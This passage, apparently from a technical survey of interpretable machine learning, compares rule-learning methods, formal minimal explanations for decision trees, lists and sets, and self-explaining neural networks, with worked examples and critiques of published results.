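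Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) had similar trouble in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, where the original code became impractically slow beyond 1,000 candidate rules. On the datasets they could run, the results were poor, even though they chose the weights on brevity after seeing the test scores. The decision set identified forged banknotes with 65.2% accuracy, compared with about 99% for other rule learners. On two medical datasets, it was exactly as accurate as a rule set with no rules. They suspect that the code handles numerical thresholds badly.

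Default weights may explain other poor results. In *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2024) ran PyIDS with default settings on 31 datasets and obtained AUCs close to chance on several of them. On handwritten digits, PyIDS scored 52.0, compared with 99.1 for CN2. The learned sets usually had about seven rules with two conditions each, and Yang and van Leeuwen conclude that these rules covered too many cases to tell the classes apart. These results suggest that users who skip the tuning should expect poor performance, but they do not refute the 2016 scores, which came from tuned weights.

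### The smallest possible sets

Other researchers replaced the seven-part score with the simpler goal of finding the smallest set of rules that fits the data. They search for this set with solvers for logical formulas. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true, and a MaxSAT solver looks for the assignment that satisfies as many weighted preferences as possible.

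Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, measure size as the total number of conditions plus one for each rule's class. They object to counting only rules, because three rules with 100 conditions each are harder to read than five rules with 20 each. Their formula places the rules one after another in a row of slots. Each slot holds either a condition or the class that ends a rule, and variables track which training cases still satisfy the rule at each slot. The solver tries one slot, then two, and so on until it finds a set that fits. That set is the smallest possible, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

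The smallest rules for each class together make the smallest set overall, so the solver can treat the classes separately. For the ten invented patients, it finds no rules that work for lung cancer at size 1 or 2, but at size 3 it finds "if 50 or older and no allergy, then lung cancer". For asthma, the smallest size that works is 4, which allows two rules: "if the patient has an allergy, then asthma" and "if under 50, then asthma". The three rules have a total size of 7 and classify all ten patients correctly. Set B, with a size of 6, classified nine correctly.

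Finding a decision set that fits the training data exactly takes a lot of computation. Yu and colleagues made 1,065 training sets from 71 public datasets and gave each method 30 minutes per training set. When the solver had to find an exact set for all classes at once, it finished on only 196 training sets. A version that tolerates errors, with a fixed trade-off between errors and size, finished on 1,024. Its decision sets had an average size of 4.18, compared with 35.14 for RIPPER, a fast rule learner from 1995, and 598.05 for CN2.

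Those tiny sets are less impressive than they sound, because for more than 400 training sets the "decision set" had a size of one, meaning it gave every case the same class. The method's average accuracy was 60.91%, against 68.13% for RIPPER, with unfinished runs counted as zero. CN2 scored only 47.49%, but Yu and colleagues counted a case as wrong whenever any rule for the wrong class covered it. CN2 normally settles such conflicts by combining the rules' predictions, so the test left out part of its method.

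In *MLIC*, Malioutov and Meel (2018) had already used MaxSAT to learn rules for a single class and assigned every other case to the remaining class. Their learner minimizes the number of conditions plus λ times the number of training errors. On 28,170 cases from a technology forum, it matched RIPPER's accuracy (96.9% against 96.8%) with 4 conditions instead of 57.5. On census data, it was much less accurate than RIPPER (75.5% against 85.2%). The solver reached its 2,000-second limit on five of the nine datasets and returned the best rules it had found, which are not provably optimal. RIPPER took less than a second on three of those five datasets and about three minutes on the slowest.

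The size of the logical formula grows with the product of the numbers of slots, cases and features, which limits the exact approach. In *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021) shrink the formula by looking for one rule at a time. Their first stage lists every rule that makes no mistakes on the training data but would make one if any condition were removed. Among the ten patients, there are two such rules for lung cancer: the rule above and "if the patient does not smoke and has no allergy". The second stage picks the smallest set of rules that together cover the class. It keeps only the rule above, which covers all four lung cancer patients, because the other covers only patient 7. Choosing the rules is again the set cover problem, but modern solvers handle many practical cases well.

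### Column generation and Bayesian rule sets

Dash and colleagues do without a pool of frequent conditions, which can leave out good rules. They write the choice of rules for one class as an integer program, in which each possible rule has a variable that equals 1 if the set includes the rule and 0 if it does not. The aim is to minimize errors within a limit on total size. No computer could list a variable for every possible rule, so the method generates rules as it needs them:

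1. Begin with a few rules and find the best solution that may use fractions of rules, which is much easier to compute.
2. From that solution, read off a price for each positive case, which reflects how much the error would fall if the case no longer needed covering, and a price for each unit of size.
3. Search for a new rule with a negative "reduced cost", which is the number of negative cases it covers, minus the prices of the positive cases it covers, plus the price of its size.
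4. Add any such rule and return to step 1. If there is none, choose the best whole rules from those generated so far.

Suppose a rule of size 3 covers two negative cases and five positive ones. If each positive case has a dual value of 0.6 and each unit of size adds 0.2, the rule's reduced cost is 2 − 3 + 0.6 = −0.4, so it is worth adding. When the search ends because no such rule exists, the fractional solution gives a lower bound on the error of any rule set of the permitted size. Users then know how far their set can be from the best one on the training data, which is much more informative than the 2/5 bound.

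Column generation was tested on a dataset of noughts-and-crosses endgames, where the task is to recognize boards that X has won. There are eight winning lines of three squares, so the true rules have a size of 8 × 4 = 32. The method reached 100% accuracy at exactly that size in every test. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, it matched RIPPER's accuracy of about 90% with a size of 9.9, compared with 56.4 for RIPPER. With up to five minutes of training, it had the best trade-off between accuracy and size on 7 of 15 datasets. Proving that a solution is optimal is practical only for small datasets, with up to a couple of thousand cases and a few hundred features. For the largest datasets, Dash and colleagues search random samples of cases and features, which means the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

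Dash and colleagues also compared column generation with Bayesian rule sets, a method published by Tong Wang and colleagues in 2017. It starts from mined rules, expresses the preference for small sets as a prior probability, and searches by simulated annealing, which accepts some changes that make the set worse early on to avoid getting stuck. It was less accurate than column generation on all six of the larger datasets, but its sets were often much smaller, with a size of 39.1 against 88.0 on census data, for example. Changing the strength of the preference for small sets a millionfold made little difference to the size of the result. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) adapts the same kind of search to find rules that describe which people benefit most from a treatment.

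### Rules that need no tie-break

Rule sets for one class cannot conflict, because every rule makes the same prediction. With several classes, rules can conflict, and methods usually resolve this by ranking them. Yang and van Leeuwen replace the ranking with probabilities. In their example, one rule gives flights in winter snow a 0.72 chance of delay, and another gives evening flights from large airports a 0.35 chance. For a flight that satisfies both conditions, their model estimates the chance of delay as the delay rate among all past flights that satisfy at least one. Suppose 100 flights satisfy the first condition, 300 satisfy the second, and 20 satisfy both, and 14 of those 20 were late. Then 72 + 105 − 14 = 163 of 380 flights were late, and the prediction is 0.43.

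This is a poor estimate for the flight in question, since 14 of the 20 most similar flights were late. The poor fit is meant to discourage the learner from choosing rules that overlap and disagree, since such rules make the model's predictions worse. The learner scores a rule set by the number of bits needed to write down the rules plus the number needed to write down the training labels with the help of the rules. A lower total is better, and since both parts are measured in bits, there are no weights to tune.

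On 31 datasets, Yang and van Leeuwen's method and CN2 each had the best AUC 11 times, but CN2 more often fell far behind the best. Excluding models with much worse AUCs, their method produced the fewest conditions on 16 datasets. Picking one of the matching rules at random for each case changed the AUC by less than 0.01, so in most overlaps any of the matching rules could explain the prediction. The method ran faster than PyIDS on most datasets but slower on a few of the larger ones.

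Even a relatively small decision set can be too large for anyone to keep in mind. On a dataset of medieval handwriting, the method needed 156 rules with 687 conditions. A reader can still check the one or two rules behind a particular prediction.

### Rule sets that cover more cases

In 2026, Antony and colleagues tested interpretable decision sets on twelve datasets and found that they were right 82% of the time on average, although their rules covered only 35% of the test cases. On census data the rules covered 6%. Cases that no rule covered received the default class, for which the set gives no reason. The 2016 patient model, tuned to leave no more than 15% of cases uncovered, left only 13% uncovered. However, Antony and colleagues took their candidate rules from boosted decision trees, so the two results come from rather different versions of the method.

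Their own algorithm, GraphRules, first discards candidate rules that are too long or wrong too often. It then picks the rule that covers the most cases, removes every rule that shares too large a fraction of its cases with that one, and repeats. The resulting sets covered 97% of test cases with an average accuracy of 85%, using about seven rules with at most four conditions each. A random forest did no better on 7 of the 12 datasets.

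Antony and colleagues also state a theorem that guarantees a minimum share of the best possible coverage, but it fails on a simple example. Suppose one rule covers 10 patients, and ten other rules cover 9 each. Each of the ten shares one patient with the first rule and none with the others. If the limit on overlap is 10%, GraphRules picks the first rule and discards the other ten, because each shares a ninth of its patients with the first. GraphRules then covers 10 patients, while the ten discarded rules would have covered 90. Its coverage is 11% of the best possible, below the minimum of 37% that the theorem's formula gives.

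## When the rule that fires does not explain the prediction

The rule that fires does not always explain the prediction. When a default label or a tie-break decides a case, no single rule accounts for the result. This happened in 14% to 22% of the cases in the 2016 experiments.

Such a prediction still has a reason, but the reader has to work it out. Set A, from the example with ten invented patients, predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or older and asthma for non-smokers. Patient 5, a smoker under 50, satisfies neither rule and gets the default label, asthma. The reason is the patient's age. Set A predicts asthma for everyone under 50, either through the rule for non-smokers or by default, but none of its rules has "under 50" as a condition.

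### Conflicts outside the training data

Lakkaraju and colleagues penalized overlap between rules but counted it only on the training data. Rules that never fire together in training may still conflict on a new case. In *No Silver Bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) credit this observation to a 2018 paper by Ignatiev and others.

The ten patients show how it happens. Consider these two rules:

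- If the patient does not smoke and has no allergy, then lung cancer.
- If the patient is under 50, then asthma.

The lung cancer rule covers only patient 7, and the asthma rule covers patients 5, 6, 9 and 10. The rules have no patient in common, so the 2016 objective would not penalize them for overlap. But a 30-year-old who neither smokes nor has an allergy satisfies both rules, and the training data happened to include nobody like that.

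When rules in a set can conflict, the rules that fire may not fully explain a prediction, even when they agree. Set B predicts lung cancer for smokers, lung cancer for patients of 50 or older, and asthma for patients with an allergy. Patient 1 is a smoker over 50 without an allergy, so only the two lung cancer rules fire. But smoking and age don't guarantee that prediction. Patient 4 is also a smoker over 50, and the set predicts asthma because this patient has an allergy. The full reason for patient 1's prediction therefore has to include the absence of an allergy, which is not a condition in either of the rules that fired.

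Breaking ties by F1 score turns a decision set into a decision list. Sorting the rules of Set B by their scores gives "if allergy, then asthma; else if 50 or older, then lung cancer; else if a smoker, then lung cancer; else asthma", and this list makes the same prediction as Set B for every possible patient. So if rules for different classes can conflict, a reader of the set has the same problem as a reader of a list, but isn't shown the order of the rules.

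### Minimal sufficient explanations

To test whether a rule explains a prediction, we need a definition that does not depend on how the model is written down. Research on logic and explanation supplies one. Let *v* be the case to explain, with feature values *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and let κ(*v*) be the class that the model gives it. A set *S* of features is a sufficient explanation if, for every possible input *x*,

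if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for every feature *i* in *S*, then κ(*x*) = κ(*v*).

If those features keep their values, the prediction stays the same, whatever values the others take. The explanation is minimal if dropping any feature from *S* would break this guarantee. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) calls this an abductive explanation, and other authors call it a prime implicant explanation or a sufficient reason.

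If fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, fixing more features still guarantees it. A simple algorithm can therefore find a minimal explanation by starting with all the features and trying to drop each one in turn, keeping it only if the prediction could change without it. With 20 features, this takes 20 checks, although each check may be hard. The result is minimal but not necessarily the smallest explanation, since trying the features in a different order can give a shorter one.

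A prediction may have several minimal explanations. The smallest error-free decision set for the ten patients predicts lung cancer for anyone 50 or older without an allergy, asthma for anyone with an allergy, and asthma for anyone under 50. Patient 9 is under 50 and has an allergy. Either fact alone guarantees a prediction of asthma, so each is a minimal explanation.

The opposite question is what would have to change for the prediction to change. For patient 9, both age and allergy would have to change. For patient 1, who is over 50 and has no allergy, changing either one would be enough. The two kinds of answer determine each other, because a sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from every set of features whose change could alter the prediction. Patient 1's explanation must therefore contain both age and allergy, while patient 9's needs only one of them.

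### When the fired rule is enough

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, work out when a reader can take the rule that fired as a minimal sufficient explanation. They illustrate the obstacles with four rules:

1. If salary > 0, size ≠ 140, age > 10, colour is blue and weight > 80, then class 1.
2. If salary > 0 and size = 140, then class 1.
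3. If salary > 0 and weight > 90, then class 1.
4. If size > 120 and weight < 85, then class 0.

They also assume some background knowledge: a case has a positive salary exactly when its age is at least 18.

Rules 1 and 4 conflict because they predict different classes and a blue case with a positive salary, size 130 and weight 82 satisfies both. Rules 2 and 4 also conflict, for example at size 140 and weight 82. Rules 3 and 4 cannot fire together, because no weight is both above 90 and below 85.

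Rule 1 also contains two redundant conditions. Anyone with a salary is at least 18, so "age > 10" adds nothing. Siala and colleagues call this local redundancy, because the rule's other conditions already imply the redundant one. The condition "size ≠ 140" is globally redundant, because removing it only extends rule 1 to cases of size 140, which rule 2 already puts in class 1. A reader can detect global redundancy only by comparing rules.

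A SAT solver can check for both problems. Two rules conflict if the solver finds an input that satisfies the conditions of both rules and the background knowledge. A condition is locally redundant, and can be removed, if the solver finds no input that satisfies the rest of the rule but not that condition.

The main result is that if a rule cannot conflict with any other, the features in its condition are a sufficient explanation for every case on which it fires. The explanation is also minimal if the set has no conflicts and the rule has no redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues prove this for conditions that require a feature to equal a value, such as "colour is blue". The same reasoning works for thresholds if the explanation cites the threshold and not the feature's exact value.

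The default label can make a condition in a rule unnecessary. Suppose a set has two rules, "if 50 or older and no allergy, then lung cancer" and "if under 50 and allergic, then asthma", with asthma as the default. The asthma rule fires for patient 9, but being under 50 is enough for that prediction, since patients under 50 without an allergy get asthma by default. The redundancy test compares the cases that the rules for each class cover, so it will miss the unnecessary condition unless it counts the default as a rule.

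### How often learned rules fall short

Siala and colleagues checked models from several widely used tools on public datasets. Orange, a data-mining toolkit, produced decision sets with 175 rules on average, and about half the pairs of rules with different predictions could both fire on the same input. The figure was 99% for Boomer, which learns large collections of rules that vote on each prediction. Siala and colleagues expected this because Boomer relies on overlapping votes for its accuracy.

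These percentages exaggerate how often users would meet a conflict, because they count pairs of rules that could conflict on some conceivable input, however rare. The background knowledge in the experiments ruled out contradictory values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, but not unrealistic combinations of different features.

Conflicts are hard to avoid when rules are short. Two rules exclude each other only if they set incompatible conditions on at least one feature, or if the combination is known to be impossible. "If the patient smokes" and "if the patient has an allergy" have no feature in common, so both can fire for the same patient. Adding "and has no allergy" to the smoking rule would remove the conflict but make the rule longer. This makes it hard to achieve two aims of the 2016 objective together, short rules and little overlap.

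Orange's rules had few redundant conditions. Of its 127 decision sets, 13 contained a globally redundant condition and only one contained a locally redundant condition. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, and exactly one path applies to each case, so rules cannot conflict. But redundant conditions were more common in trees. All 175 classification trees from the scikit-learn library for which the check finished within an hour contained globally redundant conditions, which made up a third of their conditions on average. Of the 177 classification trees from Interpretable AI, a tool that learns optimal trees, 135 had such conditions, which made up about a tenth of all conditions in those 135 trees.

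### Why tree paths contain surplus conditions

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, examine this problem path by path. One example is an optimal tree for noughts-and-crosses endgames, built to be small as well as accurate. One of its paths tests five yes-or-no features and predicts class 1. Features 3 and 5 are enough for that prediction, because when both are "yes", all eight combinations of the other three lead to class 1. Six of the tree's eight paths contain at least one unnecessary test.

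On 67 public datasets, an average of 32.1% of the paths in trees from Interpretable AI contained surplus features, compared with 46.9% for ITI, an older tree learner. A path in a deep tree can contain many surplus features. One path in a tree for thyroid disease was 40 steps long, although as few as five features explained its prediction. *No Silver Bullet* describes a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease in which one path has 19 tests, at least 10 of them unnecessary.

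Better learning algorithms cannot always fix this. Suppose a patient is ill if at least one of ten symptoms is present. A tree has to test the symptoms one after another, so a patient who has only the last symptom goes through ten tests. That symptom alone explains the diagnosis, but the path also lists the absence of the other nine. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree for this problem has such a path. A decision set needs only ten rules with one condition each, and every rule is a minimal explanation. These rules overlap, but they all predict illness. The paths of a tree cannot overlap, which sometimes makes its explanations longer.

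### Why lists are harder to explain than trees

A computer can easily remove the surplus from a tree path. In the noughts-and-crosses tree, three paths lead to class 0. The case above contradicts one of them only on feature 3, another only on feature 5, and the last on features 2 and 5. Fixing features 3 and 5 therefore blocks all three, so the prediction cannot change. A tree has only as many paths as leaves, so the work grows modestly with its size. Izza and colleagues took 0.06 seconds on average to remove the surplus from a whole Interpretable AI tree. But finding the smallest explanation, rather than just a minimal one, is NP-hard even for trees.

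Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) prove in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* that finding even one minimal explanation for a decision list is NP-hard. The difficulty arises because a rule fires only if every earlier rule fails, and each earlier rule can fail in several ways. Checking whether a late rule can ever fire therefore requires finding a combination of failures that are compatible with each other.

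SAT solvers address this problem, and any SAT problem can be written as a decision list. Suppose one of a formula's requirements is that "*a* or *b* or not *c*" be true. The matching rule is "if not *a*, not *b* and *c*, then negative". With one such rule for each requirement and "positive" as the default, the list predicts positive for some input exactly when the formula has a solution. Even deciding whether the list can ever predict positive is therefore as hard as SAT. *No Silver Bullet* adds that deciding whether any change to a given case would change a list's prediction is just as hard.

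For lists, the rule that fires may also be wrong as an explanation. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives an example with six yes-or-no features. The first four rules of the list are:

1. If 1 and 3, then positive.
2. Else if 2, 4 and 6, then negative.
3. Else if not 1, but 3, then positive.
4. Else if 4 and 6, then negative.

When features 2, 4 and 6 are "yes" and the others are "no", rule 2 fires. Its condition does not guarantee the prediction, because rule 1 would fire instead if features 1 and 3 were also "yes". Adding "not 3" fixes this by preventing rule 1 from firing. Feature 2 is then unnecessary, because "not 3" also prevents rule 3 from firing, and rule 4 gives the same prediction as rule 2. A minimal explanation is therefore "4 and 6, but not 3", which adds one condition to rule 2 and drops another.

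Decision sets may be as easy to explain as trees or as hard as lists. If rules never conflict and every possible case matches at least one rule, a set of features is sufficient to explain a prediction if it prevents every rule for the other classes from firing, and a computer can check this quickly. *No Silver Bullet* suggests that such sets are at least as hard to explain as lists, but this check shows otherwise. Learning such sets is harder than explaining them, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method for learning general decision sets that guaranteed both properties.

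### Must interpretable models be explained?

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude from these results that supposedly interpretable models need explaining like any others, with algorithms that compute minimal sufficient explanations. They call a model comprehensible if a person can inspect it, without a computer, and find a minimal set of features that is sufficient for the prediction. Decision trees, decision lists and decision sets do not meet this standard in general.

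They don't advise against using such models, since the algorithms are fast. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and in their experiments with lists and trees, a SAT solver took a small fraction of a second for each case. The explanation is then post-hoc, because a separate program produces it after training. But unlike LIME, the program works with the rules themselves and proves that its answer holds for every input.

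The argument assumes that an explanation fails if it is longer than necessary. One could object that a redundant explanation is still correct. If a tree path tests five features, their values together guarantee the prediction, even if two would have been enough. Marques-Silva concedes this, but answers that extra conditions draw attention to features that do not matter, and that people can keep only a few things in mind. He also argues that if redundancy were acceptable, listing every feature would be an acceptable explanation.

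The point about attention is reasonable, because a doctor who sees five findings may assume that each one made a difference and wrongly predict what the model would do for a patient who lacks one. The comparison with listing every feature is weaker, because redundancy is a matter of degree, and a path with five tests may be usable while a path with 40 is not.

A minimal explanation can also be less faithful to what the model did. In the noughts-and-crosses tree, one case reaches class 1 after tests of features 1, 2 and 4 only. Features 3 and 5 are both "yes" for this case, which is enough to fix the output, so they are a minimal sufficient explanation even though the tree never tested them. Izza and colleagues therefore prefer explanations that use only features on the path. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the reasoning process, so by their definition the full path may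 be the better explanation, because it records every test the tree made, including any that were unnecessary.

Conflicts between rules are more serious than the excess length of tree paths, because they can make the stated reason false. The rule "If the patient smokes, then lung cancer" is wrong about patient 4, whom Set B diagnoses with asthma. A doctor who relied on it would also mispredict Set B's diagnosis for other smokers with an allergy. A late rule in a decision list can be false in the same way if a reader ignores the rules before it.

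### Rules with short reasons by design

One could learn only models whose predictions always have short explanations, instead of computing such explanations afterwards. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) do this in *Interpretable DNFs* for models with yes-or-no features and two classes. A DNF is a set of rules for one class, called positive, and any case that matches no rule goes to the other class. If each rule has at most *k* conditions, the rule that fired explains a positive prediction using at most *k* features. Negative predictions can need longer explanations, because one has to show that every rule fails, which may take a different feature for each rule.

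Cooper and colleagues therefore require short explanations for both classes. They prove that a model meets this requirement exactly when rules with at most *k* conditions can describe each class. At most 2*k*ᵏ sets of features are enough to explain all of such a model's predictions, however many features the data have. For *k* = 2 the limit is 8, and for *k* = 3 it is 54.

Decision trees of depth *k* meet the requirement. Cooper and colleagues propose an alternative, the nested *k*-DNF, which builds its rules from a *k*-by-*k* grid of conditions. A rule may use conditions from several rows, up to *k* in total, but in each row it has to start from the left and cannot skip any. A negative explanation then needs at most *k* failed conditions, one per row. If two failed conditions are in the same row, any rule that uses the one on the right also uses the one on the left, so the left one alone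 blocks all those rules.

For example, the rules "if *a* and *b*, then positive" and "if *c* and *d*, then positive" form a nested 2-DNF. Citing one failed condition from each rule is enough to explain a negative prediction. A decision tree needs depth four to represent the same rules.

Cooper and colleagues compared these models with decision trees of depth *k* on 11 datasets and found their accuracy comparable, which is a fair description when *k* is small. With *k* = 3, the better of two versions of the nested rules scored 87.1% on a dataset of lymph node diagnoses, against 79.9% for trees, and 75.7% on noughts-and-crosses, against 72.4%. With *k* = 6, trees were well ahead on noughts-and-crosses (92.3% against 79.4%) and on forged banknotes (99.0% against 90.0%). The learning algorithm was a simple heuristic, so part of this gap may come from the search rather than the form of the rules.

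## Neural networks that act as local linear models

Rules work well on tables of features that people can name, such as age or smoking. They are less useful for a photograph or a handwritten digit, because a single pixel means little on its own. Neural networks handle such inputs well but are hard to interpret. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) therefore designed a self-explaining neural network (SENN) that keeps the form of linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models.

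### From fixed weights to weights that depend on the input

A linear regression with two features predicts

*f*(*x*) = θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂ + θ₀.

If θ₁ is 3 and *x*₁ is 2, the first feature adds 6 to the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why a linear model is easy to interpret: its features are things somebody measured, each weight shows how strongly and in which direction its feature pushes the prediction, and the model adds up the contributions. But the weights are the same for every case, so the model cannot learn that a symptom matters more in older patients.

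Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola relax the model in three steps:

1. A neural network chooses new weights for each input, so the prediction becomes θ(*x*)₁*x*₁ + θ(*x*)₂*x*₂ and so on. They leave out the offset θ₀ for simplicity.
2. A small number of features *h*(*x*) replace the raw inputs. Experts can define these features, or another network can learn them.
3. A function *g* combines the contributions. It doesn't have to be a sum, but a larger contribution must never lower the output, and the contributions must not interact.

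The full model is

*f*(*x*) = *g*(θ₁(*x*)*h*₁(*x*), …, θₖ(*x*)*h*ₖ(*x*)).

A self-explaining neural network has three parts: a feature encoder *h*, a weight network θ and an aggregator *g*, which was a sum in all the experiments. The explanation of a prediction is the list of features with their weights. When the model learns its own features, people interpret each one by looking at the training images that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits, for example, one feature seemed to respond to diagonal strokes and another to stylized 2s. A model of small colour photographs classified a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that the blue background had caused the error.

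### Why the form alone explains nothing

When the weights in a weighted sum can depend on the input, many different sums give the same prediction, so a single sum may not explain it. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂ can be written as a weighted sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ with weights (*x*₂, 0) or (0, *x*₁). At the point (1, 2), where *f* equals 2, the first sum attributes the whole prediction to *x*₁ and the second attributes it to *x*₂.

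| Weights at every input | Weights at (1, 2) | Contribution of *x*₁ | Contribution of *x*₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*x*₂, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, *x*₁) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (*x*₂/2, *x*₁/2) | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row credits the whole prediction to *x*₁, the second credits it to *x*₂, and the third splits it equally between them. All three compute *x*₁*x*₂ correctly for every input, so training for accuracy alone doesn't favor any of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints, such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and no more interpretable.

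### The gradient penalty

Their solution is to make the weights describe how the prediction responds to small changes in the input. The gradient of a function, written ∇*f*, lists the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. For *x*₁*x*₂ it is (*x*₂, *x*₁), or (2, 1) at the point (1, 2). With raw inputs, the penalty is the distance between the gradient and the weights:

*L*_θ = ‖∇*f*(*x*) − θ(*x*)‖.

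The weights (2, 0) differ from the gradient by (0, 1), so their penalty is 1. The penalty is 2 for (0, 1) and about 1.12 for (1, 0.5). The explanation (2, 0) therefore has the lowest penalty at this point, although it gives *x*₂ no credit.

Using the gradient as the weights would reduce the penalty to zero, but the prediction would then be 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 instead of 2. Among weights that predict 2, the closest to the gradient are (1.6, 0.2), with a penalty of 0.89. The weights are meant to add up to the prediction and also show how it responds to small changes, but for this function they cannot do both.

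The same argument shows which functions the penalty rules out. With raw inputs and no offset, the prediction is θ(*x*)·*x*, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. If the penalty is zero everywhere, the weights equal the gradient, so

*f*(*x*) = ∇*f*(*x*)·*x*.

For *x*₁*x*₂, the right-hand side is 2*x*₁*x*₂, so the equation fails wherever the product is not zero. The functions that satisfy it are those whose output doubles when all the inputs double. The larger of two numbers is one example, but it has a kink where the numbers are equal. A function that is smooth everywhere, including at zero, satisfies the equation only if it is a linear regression without an offset. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network towards the simple model it was meant to improve on.

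An offset that depends on the input would restore the lost flexibility. At (1, 2), the weights (2, 1) and an offset of −2 give both the right prediction and the right gradient, but the weights would not explain the offset.

Learned features also restore flexibility. The general penalty is

*L*_θ = ‖∇*f*(*x*) − θ(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)‖,

where *J*(*x*) is the table of rates at which each feature changes with each input. An encoder could compute the single feature *h*(*x*) = *x*₁*x*₂ and always give it a weight of 1. Predictions would then be correct and the penalty zero everywhere, but the explanation would be useless, because the encoder would have done all the work out of sight.

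Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make this less likely by requiring the features to retain enough information for a decoder to reconstruct the input. They also encourage each input to activate only a few features, and they use a smaller network for the encoder than for the weights. The full training loss is

*L*_y(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ*L*_θ(*f*) + ξ*L*_h(*x*, *x̂*).

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second is the gradient penalty, and the third penalizes differences between the input *x* and its reconstruction *x̂*. The user sets λ and ξ, the weights on the last two terms. No term measures whether a person can understand the features.

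### The original tests

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by removing one feature at a time and checking whether the probability of the predicted class fell more when the removed feature had a larger weight. SENN did better than LIME and SHAP on this test.

Removing a feature is easier to define for SENN than for other models, because setting the feature's weight to zero deletes its term from the sum. In an ordinary image network, testers have to replace pixels with black or an average colour, which has the same drawback as deleting words from a review. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think zeroing the weight makes the test more reliable for their model, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because the weight network still receives the "removed" feature. For example, if a model computes *x*₁*x*₂ with the weights (*x*₂, 0), setting the second weight to zero changes nothing, so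 *x*₂ appears irrelevant. But when *x*₁ is 1, changing *x*₂ itself from 2 to 0 would change the prediction from 2 to 0.

The second test measured stability. For each input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched nearby inputs for the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the features. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the post-hoc methods. In one example, they added a little noise to a handwritten digit. The network's predicted probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed considerably. SENN's stability is not surprising, since its training rewarded stable weights. Stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation that was identical for every input would be perfectly stable.

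The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, SENN's accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting, raising the error rate from 0.89% to 1.3%. On COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with risk scores from a commercial program, SENN scored 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. This comparison shows the benefit of letting the weights vary, but not how SENN compares with an unrestricted network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SENN scored 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered typical for a network of its size. Larger standard networks of the time reached about 93%.

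### When the learned features change

The gradient penalty is meant to keep the weights stable, but it does not stabilize the features. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 learned features on handwritten digits, then searched for limited changes to an image that would alter its features but not the predicted digit. In one case, they made the features of a 9 resemble those of a 2. The model still classified the image as a 9, and the weights hardly changed.

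The attack worked across the test set. An altered image's features were usually closer to those of some image of a different digit than an unaltered image's features were to those of its nearest neighbour of the same digit. The stability measure used in 2018 would not reveal this problem, because it divides the change in the weights by the change in the features, so a large change in the features improves the score. Zheng and colleagues also broke the explanations of a network that compares images with learned prototypes, even though its constant weights give it a perfect stability score.

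For the altered 9, the model combined the features of a 2 with the weights of a 9 and still produced a 9. Zheng and colleagues had expected the weights to change with the features and could not explain why they didn't. The weight network, which has access to the whole image, may have largely determined the answer on its own.

In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) question more broadly what SENN adds. The last layer of an ordinary network already computes a weighted sum of learned features, using fixed weights. SENN instead generates the weights with a second black box. Lobet and Chiaromonte's model, PiNet, learns only the weights and applies them to features people choose in advance, such as the pixels of an image.

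Fixing the features does not solve the problem either. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to tell whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle. A version with a very simple final stage in its weight network was accurate, but its weights located the triangles little better than chance. The network could classify the image first and then spread the result over arbitrary pixels, as long as the sum was correct. Versions that built the map of weights through layers suited to images did find the triangles. Showing the model the correct pixels for 25 training images, 3% of the total, substantially improved its explanations.

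### One network for each feature

Ji and colleagues observe that later models in the SENN family moved away from the gradient penalty. Neural additive models avoid the ambiguity by preventing a feature's contribution from depending on any other feature. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), who introduced them in *Neural Additive Models*, train a separate small network for each feature and add up the outputs:

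*f*(*x*) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

Each network has a single input, so a graph can show everything it does. In a model of California house prices, the curve for local income rises, and the curve for longitude jumps at San Francisco and Los Angeles. Agarwal and colleagues call these graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction.

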